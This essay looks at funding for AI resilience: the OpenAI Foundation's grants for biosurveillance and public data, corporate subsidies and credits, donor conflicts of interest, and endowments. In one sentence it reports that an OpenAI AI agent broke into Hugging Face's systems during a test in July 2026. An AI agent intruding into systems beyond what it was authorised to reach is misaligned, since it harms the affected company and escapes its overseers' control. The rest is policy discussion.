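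The foundation has a programme for "AI resilience", meaning society's ability to cope with the risks of AI. It covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June 2026 that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. That is over ten times the grants that AI and cloud companies gave to open-source security in March, although only part of it will go to the defenses discussed here.

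The foundation's priorities fit the classification well. Zaremba, who runs the programme, notes that large companies can spend heavily on securing their own systems, so the foundation expects to focus on organisations with less money. In biology, it favours methods that work against any pathogen, such as early detection, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. It has given SecureBio's detection team $17.2 million, nearly six times the earlier Open Philanthropy grant, to expand monitoring and produce results faster.

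The foundation is also paying for public data. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets, and explains that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. One project will collect data on how the body absorbs and distributes drugs, to help AI predict which drug candidates will fail.

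Other companies mostly give access to their own products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI will subsidise security tools, training and technical support for water utilities, local governments, community banks and others. In October, Britain put £100 million of public money into a new AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million, none of it in cash, according to Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a research fund supported by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies.

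| Donor and purpose | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | More than $130 million | Grants |
| OpenAI Foundation, public health data | More than $125 million | Grants |
| OpenAI, security for essential services | $1 billion | Subsidised tools, training and support |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, British biosecurity lab | Up to £200 million | Credits, access to models and technical support |
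| Nvidia, British AI safety research | $250 million | Computing power |
| Four AI developers and several philanthropies, AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Grants |

The joint fund is about a hundredth the size of OpenAI's programme of subsidised tools. Free-riding could explain some of the difference, because each developer benefits from safety research that the others fund. Gifts of products, like Anthropic's credits for open-source projects, also cost the companies less than the stated amounts.

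OpenAI's subsidised tools are mostly private goods, so they help users who lack money but do little about free-riding. The training and support may be the most useful part for a utility with no security staff. Credits can help the British lab design a vaccine faster but can't pay for the laboratory work and human trials that follow.

### Can defenders rely on the money?

The OpenAI Foundation has started to keep its promises. In 2025 it gave away only about $41 million, but it didn't receive most of its wealth until late in the year. In early 2026, Taylor promised in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation would invest at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programmes. By December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

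The OpenAI Foundation's larger promise is $25 billion for AI resilience and curing diseases. It hasn't set a deadline or said how it will divide the money between the two. It isn't legally a private foundation, so it doesn't have to follow the rule that American private foundations generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year. Under that rule, it would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year.

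Almost all of the foundation's wealth is also in a single company, OpenAI. If OpenAI does well because its models become much more capable, the foundation will have more to spend on the resulting risks. But if one of those models helped cause a disaster, the shares could lose much of their value when the money was needed most.

A one-off grant can pay for a dataset that stays useful after the grant ends, but sewage monitoring stops when the money runs out. Joint funds can also be fragile. For example, the Meridian Institute, which first managed the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down.

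### When the donor profits from the threat or the cure

OpenAI sells models that could help attackers as well as defenders. In July 2026, during a test, one of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) quotes Zaremba comparing AI to fire and electricity, which people can't "align" and have to withstand. The comparison leaves out that OpenAI decides when to release its models and with what safeguards. A company that only makes donations can choose how much to give, but one that had to pay for the harm its models caused would have a reason to prevent that harm as well as to fund defenses against it.

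That supports adding liability rules, but it is a poor reason to refuse the money. Other developers would still create similar risks if OpenAI stopped, and a sewage monitor works equally well whoever pays for it.

Independence matters more when the recipient also judges the donor. Besides monitoring sewage, SecureBio tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. SecureBio says that the foundation's grant won't influence what it says about any company's models, and that the foundation agrees. This is reassuring, but an organisation can become more cautious about criticising a large donor without being asked. Funding from several unconnected donors would protect SecureBio's independence better than this assurance does.

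OpenAI can also profit from the defenses it supports. A utility that learns to use subsidised tools may become a paying customer when the subsidy ends, and open health data makes AI models more useful to drug companies. OpenAI's stakes in Valthos and Red Queen Bio could also pay off. These interests can make its support more dependable, just as Google's advertising income supports Safe Browsing. But they also give OpenAI a reason to favour defenses that use a lot of AI over masks and air filters, which may protect people more cheaply.

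Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* describes a gift with less obvious commercial value. OpenAI is paying the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, to build an international system for sharing information about biological threats from AI. Competing developers have reasons to keep such information to themselves, so it is sensible for a neutral organisation to manage the sharing. OpenAI chose the initiative as one of 14 recipients from more than 400 applications.

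An endowment would give donors less influence over the work and make the funding last longer. If a fund could safely spend 4% of its value each year, $2.5 billion would pay indefinitely for the $100 million-a-year detection system that IFP proposes. The $2.5 billion is a tenth of what the OpenAI Foundation has promised for resilience and curing diseases. The foundation would have to sell shares to set up the fund, but once it did, the detection system would no longer depend on OpenAI's share price or on an annual vote in Congress.
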